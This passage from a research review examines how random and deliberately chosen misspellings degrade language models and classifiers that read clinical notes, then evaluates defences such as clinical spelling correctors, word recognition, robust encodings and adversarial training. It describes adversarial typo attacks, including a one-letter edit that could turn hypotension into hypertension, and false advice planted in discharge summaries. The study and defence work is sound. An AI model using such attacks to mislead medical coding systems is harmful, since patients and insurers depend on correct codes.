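*Large Language Model Sensitivity to Data Perturbations in Radiology Report Classification*, by Sorin, Collins and Korfiatis, reports a clearer loss on a simpler task. The study used 2,200 CT reports from patients checked for a blood clot in the lung, and half the reports were positive. Removing 120 random characters from each report lowered the accuracy of Gemini-1.5-Flash-001 from 0.967 to 0.937, which is about 66 more mistakes. The accuracy of the later Gemini-1.5-Flash-002 fell from 0.984 to 0.975, or about 20 more mistakes.

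Sorin and colleagues mention cyberattacks as a concern, but they removed characters at random, so their results don't measure what an attacker could do. They also don't give the length of the reports, so the share of damaged words is unknown.

### One to five typos in a colonoscopy report

Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, tested a system that recommends when a patient should have another colonoscopy after polyps are removed. The language model Phi-4 extracts details such as the size and diagnosis of each polyp, and a separate program applies the British guidelines to them. On clean reports, the recommendation was correct for 96 of 100 patients at one hospital trust and 93 of 100 at another.

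For the typo test, the researchers made one to five changes to each report from the first trust. They swapped, deleted and inserted letters, split words and changed capitals. F1 scores for the extracted details fell "only modestly", and diagnosis and specimen type stayed stable. Polyp size was the detail most sensitive to the changes. One likely reason is that a damaged number is hard to repair from context, whereas "adenmoa" almost certainly means "adenoma". Size helps determine whether a polyp counts as advanced, which can change the date of the next examination.

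Zecevic and colleagues deliberately misspelled "polyp", "adenoma" and "dysplasia", which makes their test slightly harsher than random noise. But they required only one misspelling of each term per set of 100 reports, whereas an attacker would misspell the decisive term wherever it appeared in a particular report. They describe how typos affected the extracted details but not the final recommendations, so it is unclear how many patients would have received a different follow-up date.

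The system's design limits the effect of a typo. The language model never chooses the follow-up date, and a clinician can inspect the extracted details before accepting the recommendation. A misread polyp size can still cause harm, but it is easier to find than a wrong code from a network that gives only a score.

### The 10 percent threshold

In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* (2025), Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon predicted whether 35,774 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III would die, using notes from their first 24 hours. They added misspellings and missing spaces to 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of the words. They used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, only to create the misspellings and correct errors, and made the predictions with conventional classifiers such as logistic regression. The study is therefore relevant to only some claims about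 language models.

These classifiers tolerated error rates below 10 percent but performed worse at 10 percent and above. Sarwar and colleagues call the decline significant in their summary but "not substantial" in their results. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.

The threshold probably depends on the design. Each patient's notes became one long text, which the program reduced to word counts or an average of the word vectors. A misspelled word has little influence on such an average. The classifiers also learned from notes with the same error rate as the test notes, so they could adapt to the errors. A coding model that relies on one mention of a rare procedure might fail at a much lower error rate.

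Sarwar and colleagues slightly understated the error rates in their experiment because they treated MIMIC-III as free of errors. They knew of no study that had reported textual mistakes in it, but Fivez and colleagues had collected misspellings from the database in 2017.

The same study includes a test on notes from 26 Australian aged care homes, which contained natural errors such as "tioleted" and "optomristrist". Mixtral marked 7.5 percent of the words as errors, but the true rate is probably lower because it also marked correct abbreviations such as "RN". Correcting the notes with Mixtral changed the score for predicting falls and depression by only 0.002 to 0.004.

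Natural typos seem to have made almost no difference in these notes, which is some evidence against the claim that they already make clinical classifiers less accurate. But the test is incomplete, because Mixtral removed only about half of the errors in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

### Patient messages

Losses were larger on shorter texts. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, June 2025) tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med on questions from patients, using 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. A program inserted or replaced letters at 3 percent of positions, which damages about one in seven words if the average word has five letters.

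The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have a test or other service. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they asked the same question again. Typos changed an additional 7.0 percent of the answers about managing at home, 3.1 percent of those about seeing a clinician and 0.9 percent of those about tests or other services.

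In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examination questions. The table compares the effects of typos and other changes, averaged over the four models.

| Change | Advice on managing at home that changed | Diagnostic accuracy on written cases |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0% | −7.0% |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | −8.7% |
| Capital letters throughout | 5.4% | −8.0% |
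| Lower case throughout | 6.0% | −7.7% |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | −5.2% |
| Patient's sex swapped | 7.8% | −7.7% |
| Dramatic language | 12.9% | not tested |

Typos did no more harm than most of the other changes, and writing everything in capitals lowered diagnostic accuracy slightly more than typos did. Capital letters can alter the tokens a model receives, but they leave every word correctly spelled. The models were evidently sensitive to many superficial changes besides misspelling. Dramatic language, such as "Oh god, I've developed a rash", changed the advice most.

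The typos made the models slightly less likely to recommend seeing a clinician, but the change in how often the models recommended managing at home was too small to distinguish from chance. The typos therefore didn't shift the advice in one consistent direction. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that answers change, not that a particular edit reliably makes them better or worse.

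Patient messages are also a different kind of text from clinical notes. In the cancer cases, the program misspelled only the patient's own message and left the list of diagnoses and drugs intact. The results are therefore more relevant to chatbots that answer patients than to software that reads a doctor's discharge summary. Patients do make typing errors, and Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14 percent of health searches contain a typo.

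Differences in text length may explain much of the contrast with Koo's results, because random typos rarely damage every mention of a repeated term. A discharge summary can repeat an important diagnosis, while a patient may mention a symptom only once. None of these studies varied length separately, so this explanation is untested.

### Everyday tasks

For comparison, the broadest recent test on ordinary language is *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Its typo generator, MulTypo, imitates human typing errors. It puts typos more often in longer words, replaces letters with those on neighboring keys, swaps only letters typed by different hands and leaves numbers unchanged. In English, human judges found an average of 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo errors natural, compared with about 5 of 15 for typos generated without regard to keyboard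 layout.

The 18 models were versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks included reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics and translation. The table shows the average score in English when the text had one typo for every ten words.

| Family | Clean | With typos | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 56.4 | 57.5 | +2.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 57.5 | 55.8 | −3.0% |
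| Qwen3 | 62.3 | 58.8 | −5.6% |

These changes overlap with those found on medical text. Koo found almost no loss at error rates of 5 to 15 percent, and Gourabathina and colleagues found a loss of about 7 percent on short cases. The type of task seems to matter more than whether the text is medical. In the MulTypo experiments, models were fairly robust when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but much more sensitive to errors in multi-step mathematical problems.

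Realistic typos can also do less harm than artificial ones. At a typo rate of 40 percent, gemma-3-4b-it scored 42.7 on mathematics with MulTypo's keyboard-based typos and 26.0 with typos that did not follow the keyboard layout. Its reading comprehension scores were much closer, at 64.9 and 63.2. The researchers suggest that the models' training data already contained many ordinary typing errors.

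Joshi and colleagues changed up to half the letters in a word, and Gourabathina and colleagues' program produced forms such as "feWw", with a capital letter in the middle. Few people would make errors like these by accident, so the results may overstate the harm from ordinary typos. They also don't measure the harm from errors that an attacker selects.

Larger models often lost less performance to typos. Averaged over all the languages, the relative loss with 10 percent typos fell from 9.9 percent for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7 percent for the largest, and from 9.5 to 4.3 percent for OLMo. Qwen showed no such pattern, with losses of 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 percent from smallest to largest. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores, but neither that nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made them more robust.

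### Medical models and general models

If exposure to clinical writing made models fragile, medical language models should lose more accuracy than general ones when the text is altered. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with three medical models, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. It used 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, for each kind of alteration.

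The experiment didn't include misspellings, although "diabetees" for "diabetes" is given as an example of a harmless change. The program replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", or rephrased the sentence. With synonyms, the share of valid (though not necessarily correct) responses fell by 3.1 to 3.2 percentage points for the general models and by 2.4 to 3.0 for the medical ones. With rephrasing, it fell by 4.6 to 5.0 points for the general models and by 4.7 to 5.8 for the medical ones. There were 100 questions, so one point is a single response.

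The study therefore gives no clear reason to think that medical training makes a model more fragile, and it can't settle the question for typos. Alkaeed also cites *RAmBLA* (Bolton and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated language models on biomedical questions. GPT-4's F1 score there stayed at 0.84 after three single-letter changes, which agrees with the other results for small numbers of random typos.

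### Edits chosen to do harm

Several recent studies chose edits to cause errors in medical language models, but those edits changed the text's content, not its spelling. In *Embeddings to Diagnosis* (2025), Vijayaraj hid symptoms, reversed findings, substituted synonyms and altered numbers. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B, and part of the test used 90 real notes from MIMIC-IV. Hiding medical terms lowered diagnostic accuracy most, and altering numbers lowered it least.

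If one of these edits removes the mention of chest pain from a note, a different diagnosis may be correct given the remaining information, and a human reader could change theirs too. Unlike a typo, such an edit doesn't preserve the note's meaning, so it isn't an adversarial example by the usual definition.

False statements can also mislead models. HLTH (2026) reports a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in which researchers inserted one invented recommendation into real MIMIC discharge summaries. In one summary, the advice for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet was to "drink cold milk". Several of the nine models repeated such advice as if it were valid.

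*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares false content with a harmless change of wording. False content lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8 points for the open models and 8.0 points for GPT-4.1-Nano. Replacing professional terms with everyday ones lowered it by 1.8 points for the open models and did not lower it for GPT-4.1-Nano. As with the cancer names added to pathology reports, false content may do more damage than misspellings.

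Researchers have studied typos chosen to cause errors outside medicine. MulTypo's developers cite *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that damaged input disrupts complex reasoning. Typos chosen in the same way could also disrupt a medical coding model.

We can't use the tests with random typos to estimate how a language model would handle deliberately chosen ones, because chosen typos did far more damage than random ones in the original experiment on discharge summaries. A language model that understands almost every misspelling of "tracheostomy" could still fail on a few, and a search through hundreds of variants might find them. It could also be much harder to fool, because it can infer a procedure from the rest of the note.

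### Older models and missing tests

The table gives the age of the main language models in these typo tests as of December 2026.

| Model | Released | Age in years | Medical text in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.8 | Patient messages and short cases |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 2.7 | Patient messages and short cases |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash-001 | May 2024 | 2.6 | CT reports |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 2.4 | Discharge summaries |
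| Gemini-1.5-Flash-002 | September 2024 | 2.3 | CT reports |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 2.0 | Colonoscopy and pathology reports |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | February 2025 | 1.8 | Discharge summaries |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1.8 | None |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 1.7 | None |

Even the October 2026 colonoscopy study used a model that was almost two years old, because British hospitals generally prefer to process patient records on their own computers, which limits the size of the model. Results for small, older models can therefore remain relevant to hospitals after the leading companies have released several newer generations.

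The leading models of late 2026 probably cope better with random typos than earlier models did. The second version of Gemini-1.5-Flash lost less accuracy than the first, and the larger Gemma and OLMo models lost less than the smaller ones. But no published test seems to have measured how the late-2026 models perform on misspelled clinical notes. Delaunay's comparison of decision models dates from November 2026, but its medical texts consisted of filler and planted signs of illness.

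No one has tested either random typos or typos chosen to mislead the model on a language model trained to assign ICD codes. The Qwen3-4B model that Wang, Li and colleagues trained for coding would be a natural choice, since it outperformed older classifiers on the 50 most frequent codes. Researchers could give it the same damaged summaries as PLM-ICD and compare how much each model's performance drops, then repeat the test with chosen typos.

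Misspelled abbreviations are another gap. Joshi and colleagues list abbreviations among the variations they still want to study, and the other experiments do not report separate results for them. A model that handles "dicsharge" may still miss that "uri" should have been "uti". No one has tested a current language model with the same chosen typos on matched clinical and ordinary English documents, the comparison that Raja and Tuwani's claim requires.

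## Defences against misspellings and what they cost

A hospital can repair misspelled words before they reach the classifier, change how the classifier represents words by regrouping them, or train it on misspelled text. In tests on ordinary English sentences where the attacker could adapt to the defence, repairing or regrouping words protected classifiers much better than training on misspelled text did. There is less evidence on medical coding, where two studies applied robustness training to ICD models but scored the models' explanations rather than their accuracy on misspelled notes.

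### Correctors built for clinical notes

Fivez and colleagues used the misspellings they had collected from MIMIC-III to test a spelling corrector. For each misspelled word, their program does the following:

1. It lists candidate words within two edits of the misspelling, or with a similar sound, from a medical lexicon and a general dictionary.
2. It converts up to nine words on each side into vectors and adds them up, giving nearby words more weight.
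3. It measures how similar each candidate's vector is to that sum.
4. It divides the similarity by the number of edits, and by a further 1.5 if the candidate never appeared in the training notes.
5. It picks the candidate with the highest score.

The right correction for a misspelling can depend on the surrounding words. "Enemia" should become "anemia" after "iron deficiency due to" but "enema" after "fluid injected with".

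The program corrected 88.2 percent of the 873 misspellings. HunSpell, the spell checker in Chrome and Firefox, corrected 52.7 percent. But a simpler method that ignored context corrected 87.9 percent, three words fewer than the program, when it used word counts from the same 425 million words of hospital notes. Most of the program's advantage over HunSpell therefore seems to come from clinical vocabulary and word counts.

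Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar (2022), in *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Clinical Text via Conditional Independence*, split the task between two models. A language model estimates how well each candidate x fits the surrounding text c. A model of typing errors estimates how likely someone who meant x would be to type the misspelling y. If the typo depends only on the intended word and not on the context, the best correction is

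x̂ = argmaxₓ [log p(x | c) + log p(y | x)].

For the second term, Kim and colleagues use

log p(y | x) = −C · d(x, y),

where d is the number of inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters. They set C to 5, so each extra edit divides a candidate's probability by e⁵, or about 150.

One of their examples is "lower lobes of the lugns". The table works through it with invented probabilities for the language model.

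| Candidate | p(x given c) | Log | Edits | −5 × edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lungs | 0.30 | −1.2 | 1 | −5 | −6.2 |
| lung | 0.20 | −1.6 | 2 | −10 | −11.6 |
| lugs | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 1 | −5 | −18.8 |

"Lung" fits the context almost as well as "lungs" but needs a second edit, while "lugs" needs only one edit but makes no sense here. The real program builds candidates letter by letter and keeps only those that can still become dictionary words. It also divides each total by the word's length, which doesn't change the candidates' order in this example.

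After a doctor fixed 30 wrong answers in the MIMIC-III test set, this method corrected 96.6 percent of the misspellings, compared with 92.1 percent for the earlier program. The language model alone corrected only 37.3 percent, because many words can fit a gap. Both teams also trained their programs on MIMIC-III notes, so accuracy may be lower at other hospitals. Kim and colleagues' method scored at most 69.5 percent on health questions written by patients, which are more informal and include errors that form real words.

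### Rare drugs, acronyms and wrong corrections

These accuracy figures apply only to words already known to be misspelled. In practice, a corrector also has to decide which words to change, and this is hard in clinical text. More than half of the words the spell checker flagged in Tolentino and colleagues' vaccine reports were spelled correctly. In carefully edited discharge summaries that average fewer than one misspelling each, most of a corrector's changes could be to words that were already right.

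Kim and colleagues' program corrected 131 of 137 misspelled names of drugs and other substances (95.6 percent), slightly below its rate for the average word. The six failures might do more harm than the original typos. A typo read as an unknown token only removes evidence for a code, while a wrong correction can add evidence for a different treatment and would leave no misspelling for a reader to notice.

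New drug names are a particular problem for a corrector that can only produce words in its dictionary. If a name is missing, the corrector can't restore it when it is misspelled, and may flag the correct spelling as an error. Fivez and colleagues found that the corrections missing from their dictionary were mostly specialized medical terms or inflected forms of common ones. Adding them raised accuracy from 88.2 to 93.0 percent. Their program corrected only 57 percent of artificial misspellings when the right word had never appeared in the training notes.

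Neither test measured performance on acronyms, because Fivez and colleagues deliberately left abbreviations out of their examples and Kim and colleagues reused those examples. If a typo turns "uti" into "uri", a dictionary check misses it because both are valid terms. Applying the formula to every word wouldn't solve this either. Keeping "uri" takes no edits and changing it to "uti" takes one, so the program would make the change only if the context made "uti" about 150 times as likely as "uri".

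Long medical terms can also be easy to confuse. In one patient question, the misspelling of "prostatectomy" (removal of the prostate) was closer to "proctectomy" (removal of the rectum) than to the intended word. The language model gave the right word a high score, but a note with less context might not have provided enough evidence.

Typos are harder to defend against when an attacker chooses them. The assumption that a typo doesn't depend on its context is reasonable for accidental typos, but an attacker picks each one for its effect in a particular note. "Tracheostomy" has about 650 one-edit misspellings if any letter can replace any other. If a corrector failed on 3.4 percent of them, as it did on the natural misspellings, the attacker would have about 22 to choose from. The true number may be lower, since a long word with one wrong letter is usually easy to recognize.

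### Large language models as correctors

A large language model can find and correct errors in one step, but it can also rewrite text that was correct. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (Kawai, Sakashita et al., 2026) tested seven open models on 31 short Japanese pathology reports. Each word had a 10 percent chance of being given an error, such as a missing character, two swapped characters or a wrong kanji. A pathologist then counted the models' correct and incorrect changes. The table shows results for five of the models.

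| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Large deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 0.743 | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0 |
| SIP-jmed-llm-3 (medical) | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 4 |
| MedGemma-27b (medical) | 0.827 | 0.578 | 0.680 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-27b | 0.759 | 0.538 | 0.630 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.559 | 0.491 | 0.523 | 1 |

Even the best model corrected only about seven in ten typos (its recall), and only about three quarters of its changes were right (its precision). At that recall, about nine of the thirty typos in an attacked discharge summary would remain uncorrected.

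Medical training seems to have helped, since MedGemma did better than Gemma 3. SIP-jmed sometimes fixed difficult pathology errors that the others missed, but it also omitted or distorted whole phrases or sentences four times. For a coding system, losing a phrase that names a diagnosis would be worse than a typo in it.

These results may not carry over to English, which has no kanji errors. Kawai and colleagues used compressed versions of most models and did not test commercial ones. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Mixtral, an older open model, did worse on the Australian care notes, where it left about half the errors in a sample uncorrected.

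### Word recognition in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues designed their corrector to resist attack. It reduces each word to its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. A recurrent network takes the whole sentence in this form and predicts the intended words, which then go to the classifier. "Pneumonia" and "pnuemonia" reduce to the same form, so swapping two inner letters has no effect.

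The network can produce only 10,000 common words from the training texts. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for all other words: leaving the word unchanged, using a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing the word with "a", which is neutral in film reviews.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews. For each defence, the attacker searched again for typos that would fool the defended system.

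| Defence | No attack | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recognition with second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
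| Word recognition, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The system had a lower error rate in recovering words with the second network (6.9 percent) than with the neutral word (10.6 percent). But the neutral word gave better protection because it left the attacker fewer options. With the neutral word, 100 different edits to a word produced only about 11 different inputs for BERT, compared with about 30 when unknown words were left unchanged.

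Replacing unknown words with "a" would be risky in clinical notes. On a task that compares sentences from news articles, this method lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89 to 84 percent because the program changed correctly spelled names. A recognizer limited to 10,000 words would erase most of the rare diseases and drugs in the 51,917-word vocabulary of Raja and Tuwani's coding network, even when they are spelled correctly. The second network would be safer but would need training on a large collection of clinical text.

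### Robust encodings

*Robust Encodings*, by Jones and colleagues, gives up on finding the intended word. Instead, it treats words that are easily mistyped for one another as the same word:

1. List 100,000 frequent English words.
2. Link any two words that a single typo in each could turn into the same string, as "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut".
3. Divide the linked words into groups, each represented by its most frequent member.
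4. Replace every word in a text with its group's representative. Treat a typo as the most frequent word it could have come from, and replace any other unknown string with a placeholder.
5. Train and run the classifier only on the replaced text.

The attacker may put one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. This allows 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable", but most become identical after step 4. For 66 percent of film-review sentences, every allowed version becomes the same text. For the rest, the classifier can usually be tested on every version that remains. If the classifier is right on all of them, no attack of this kind can succeed on that sentence. A failed search for harmful typos can't guarantee this, because a better search might find some.

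Larger groups give the attacker fewer distinct inputs but also hide more differences from the classifier. Jones and colleagues balance the two by choosing groups that maximize

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab.

Stability (Stab) is higher when typos of a word lead to fewer different representatives. Fidelity (Fid) is higher when frequent words stay in separate groups. The paper sets γ to 0.3.

BERT's average accuracy across six English tasks fell from 86.2 percent to 6.6 percent under attack. Robust encodings lowered its accuracy on clean text to 76.1 percent but kept it at 71.3 percent or higher under any allowed attack. The word recognizer from Pruthi and colleagues reached only 35.3 percent in this test, where the attacker could misspell every word rather than just one or two.

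All the misspellings quoted earlier from the attacked discharge summaries, including "tacheostomy" and "cbg", are of the type this guarantee covers. But Jones and colleagues tested only general English, and medical vocabulary contains many similar terms with different meanings. Step 2 would link each pair in this table.

| Term | Similar term | A typo they share |
|---|---|---|
| hypotension (low blood pressure) | hypertension (high blood pressure) | hypetension |
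| hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) | hyperglycemia (high blood sugar) | hypeglycemia |
| ileum (part of the gut) | ilium (part of the hip bone) | ilum |
| cad (coronary artery disease) | copd (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) | cpd |

If a group contains both "hypertension" and "hypotension", the classifier can't tell them apart even in a clean note. If they are in separate groups, the defence has to assign their shared typo, "hypetension", to one of them. It would probably choose "hypertension", so an attacker could turn low blood pressure into high blood pressure by changing one letter. Short acronyms would cause the most collisions, because any two three-letter acronyms with the same first and last letters share a typo.

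Long documents also weaken the guarantee. Jones and colleagues stop checking when a text has more than 10,000 possible versions and count the attack as successful. A 1,400-word summary would exceed that limit if just 14 of its words had two possible representatives each, which would give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, versions. Limiting the attacker to a few edits would reduce this number, but thirty edits would still allow too many combinations to check one by one.

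### When the protection is worth its cost

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean text is worthwhile only if attacks are common or unusually harmful. Suppose it costs c points on clean text and gains b points on attacked text. It raises average accuracy when the share of attacked texts is greater than

q = c / (c + b).

Robust encodings lower accuracy by 10.1 points on clean text and raise it by 64.7 points on attacked text, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than 13.5 percent of texts are under attack. Word recognition with the neutral word, tested on film reviews with one chosen typo, lowers accuracy by 2.0 points on clean text and raises it by 29.2 points on attacked text, which gives a threshold of 6.4 percent. The two results come from different tasks and attacks, so they don't show which defence offers the better trade-off.

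Deliberate typos in hospital notes are probably much rarer than either figure. A hospital might still accept the defence's drawbacks if a single successful attack could be very expensive, or use the defence only on suspicious claims. The defence also helps with natural typos, but random errors do much less damage than chosen ones, so this benefit is smaller.

### Models that read letters

El Boukkouri and colleagues developed CharacterBERT with medical text in mind. It replaces BERT's word pieces with a small network that reads the letters of each word and produces one vector for the whole word. A misspelled drug name therefore stays a single unit instead of breaking into unfamiliar fragments, which helped CharacterBERT outperform BERT on heavily misspelled clinical sentence pairs.

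Those misspellings were random. The character-only model in the film-review experiment was only 32.6 percent accurate against misspellings chosen to fool it. Adding word recognition with the neutral word raised this to 55.2 percent, but a word-based model with the same protection reached 63.2 percent. Both models were small recurrent networks, so CharacterBERT might resist chosen misspellings better.

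*TokSuite* tested a newer approach, ByT5's tokenizer, which splits text into bytes and so keeps English letters separate. The model that used it lost more accuracy to typos than the one with Llama's ordinary tokenizer. Reading separate letters therefore doesn't make a model robust by itself, but the test used everyday questions, so it can't show how such a model would handle clinical terms like "choledocholithiasis".

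### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the text. The usual method adds misspelled copies of the training texts to the training set. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* also describes a white-box version that needs no misspelled copies. During training, it makes small changes to the model's internal representation of the text, choosing changes that raise the loss.

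Moradi and Samwald used the usual method, training on character-level attacks, on the four medical language models they had attacked. The table shows the average gains in points.

| Task | Text | Training examples | Gain on attacked text | Gain on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Clinical | 11,232 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Similarity | Clinical | 675 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| Question answering | Abstracts | 8,000 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
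| Relation classification | Abstracts | 2,919 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Sentence classification | Abstracts | 190,000 | 14.4 | 0.7 |

The attacked texts included word replacements as well as typos, so the gains don't reflect misspellings alone. The attacks lowered scores by about 20 points on average, and the training recovered a little more than half of that. Training on both kinds of attack recovered more (10.7 to 16.2 points) and also raised clean scores by 2.3 to 3.9 points.

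Defences rarely improve accuracy on clean text. The gains here may have occurred because most of the training sets were small, so the altered copies served as extra data. The task with by far the most training examples had the smallest gain on clean text. But in tests by Jones and colleagues, training on randomly misspelled copies lowered BERT's average clean accuracy from 86.2 to 83.1 percent, and Araujo and colleagues saw a large drop on one of their medical tasks.

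The gains on attacked text may also shrink if the attacker adapts. Moradi and Samwald seem to have measured them on texts altered to fool the original models, but an attacker who knows about the defence would search for typos that fool the retrained model. Pruthi and colleagues tested this by repeatedly attacking BERT, adding the successful attacks to its training data and retraining it until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. When they attacked the final model again, its accuracy was 47.0 percent, only 1.2 points higher than without the defence.

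The two results don't contradict each other, because film reviews and medical sentences are different tasks and this attacker tried every permitted edit. But the small gain is a good reason to doubt that improvements of 9 to 14 points would hold up against a determined attacker.

### Robustness training for medical coding

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, applied robustness training to ICD coding itself. They used a modified PLM-ICD, trained it on MIMIC-III discharge summaries and tried three methods:

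- **Input gradient regularization** adds a penalty to the loss L, so that training minimizes L + λ‖∇L‖, where the gradient is with respect to the token vectors. This makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in those vectors.
- **Projected gradient descent** finds small changes to the token vectors that raise the loss as much as possible, then trains the model to give the right codes despite them.
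- **Token masking** hides about 90 percent of the input and trains the model to give nearly the same answer from what remains.

Edin and colleagues wanted the model to ignore irrelevant words, so that the words it highlighted to explain each code would match the evidence that human annotators had marked. On 61 test summaries, the overlap, measured as F1 with one gradient-based explanation method, was 31.6 for the ordinary model, 33.0 with gradient regularization, 33.1 with token masking and 31.4 with projected gradient descent. These differences are small, and the researchers could not establish that the models had stopped relying on irrelevant words. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) later reported that gradient regularization was about as successful as training on human-marked evidence.

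A model with better explanations isn't necessarily better at withstanding typos. Raja and Tuwani's attack misspelled relevant words such as "tracheostomy", so a model that used only relevant words could still fail. Token masking might even make the attack easier, because it trains the model to predict from as little evidence as possible, so an attacker would have fewer words to misspell.

The other two methods protect against small changes to vectors, but a typo can cause a large change. In a word-piece model, a typo may also replace one token with four, which no small change to a single vector can reproduce. Gradient regularization could hinder an attacker who uses gradients to choose words, but one who deletes each word in turn and checks the scores, as Mondal's program did, wouldn't need them.

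In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) also trained an ICD-9 model on attacked MIMIC-III summaries, using word replacements instead of typos. They then looked for further replacements that would change the model's explanation without changing its codes. On a scale where 1 means no change, adversarial training raised the similarity between explanations before and after the attack from 0.35 to 0.44 with one explanation method, but left it at 0.0 with another. They warn that a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed.

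Neither study measured how many ICD codes a classifier still assigns correctly under a typo attack. Fatehi and colleagues did measure accuracy under attack when they tested removing cancer names from pathology reports as a defence, but their classifier predicted 25 cancer types instead of ICD codes.

### A clinical dictionary and typo-aware tokenization

Raja and Tuwani suggested a clinical dictionary and a tokenizer that tolerates typos. The correction experiments support the dictionary, at least for words already identified as misspelled. For Kim and colleagues' larger model, limiting corrections to dictionary words raised accuracy from 92.7 to 96.6 percent. A dictionary of local acronyms could also stop a corrector from changing valid shorthand. But a dictionary can't detect a misspelling that is itself a word, such as "fees" for "feeds", and it needs regular updates to cover new drugs.

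Robust encodings come closest to the second suggestion. They use a fixed set of word groups to make many typos harmless, but performance on clean English drops by about 10 points. A clinical version could put the words in dangerous pairs, such as "hypotension" and "hypertension", in separate groups and send typos that could come from either word to a person or a context-based corrector. It would lose part of the guarantee, because the result would then depend on what the person or corrector decided.

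A coding system could also run the classifier on both the original note and the corrected text. If the codes differed, a human coder could check the changed words. This would limit the harm from wrong corrections, but an attacker could still look for typos that the corrector misses, and every false alarm would take up a coder's time.

If one of these defences restored the lost codes, that would show that the network had failed to link the altered spelling to the original word, but not that noisy clinical writing had caused the weakness, because a corrector repairs planted typos regardless of how the network was trained. BERT had the same weakness on film reviews, where word recognition removed much of it.
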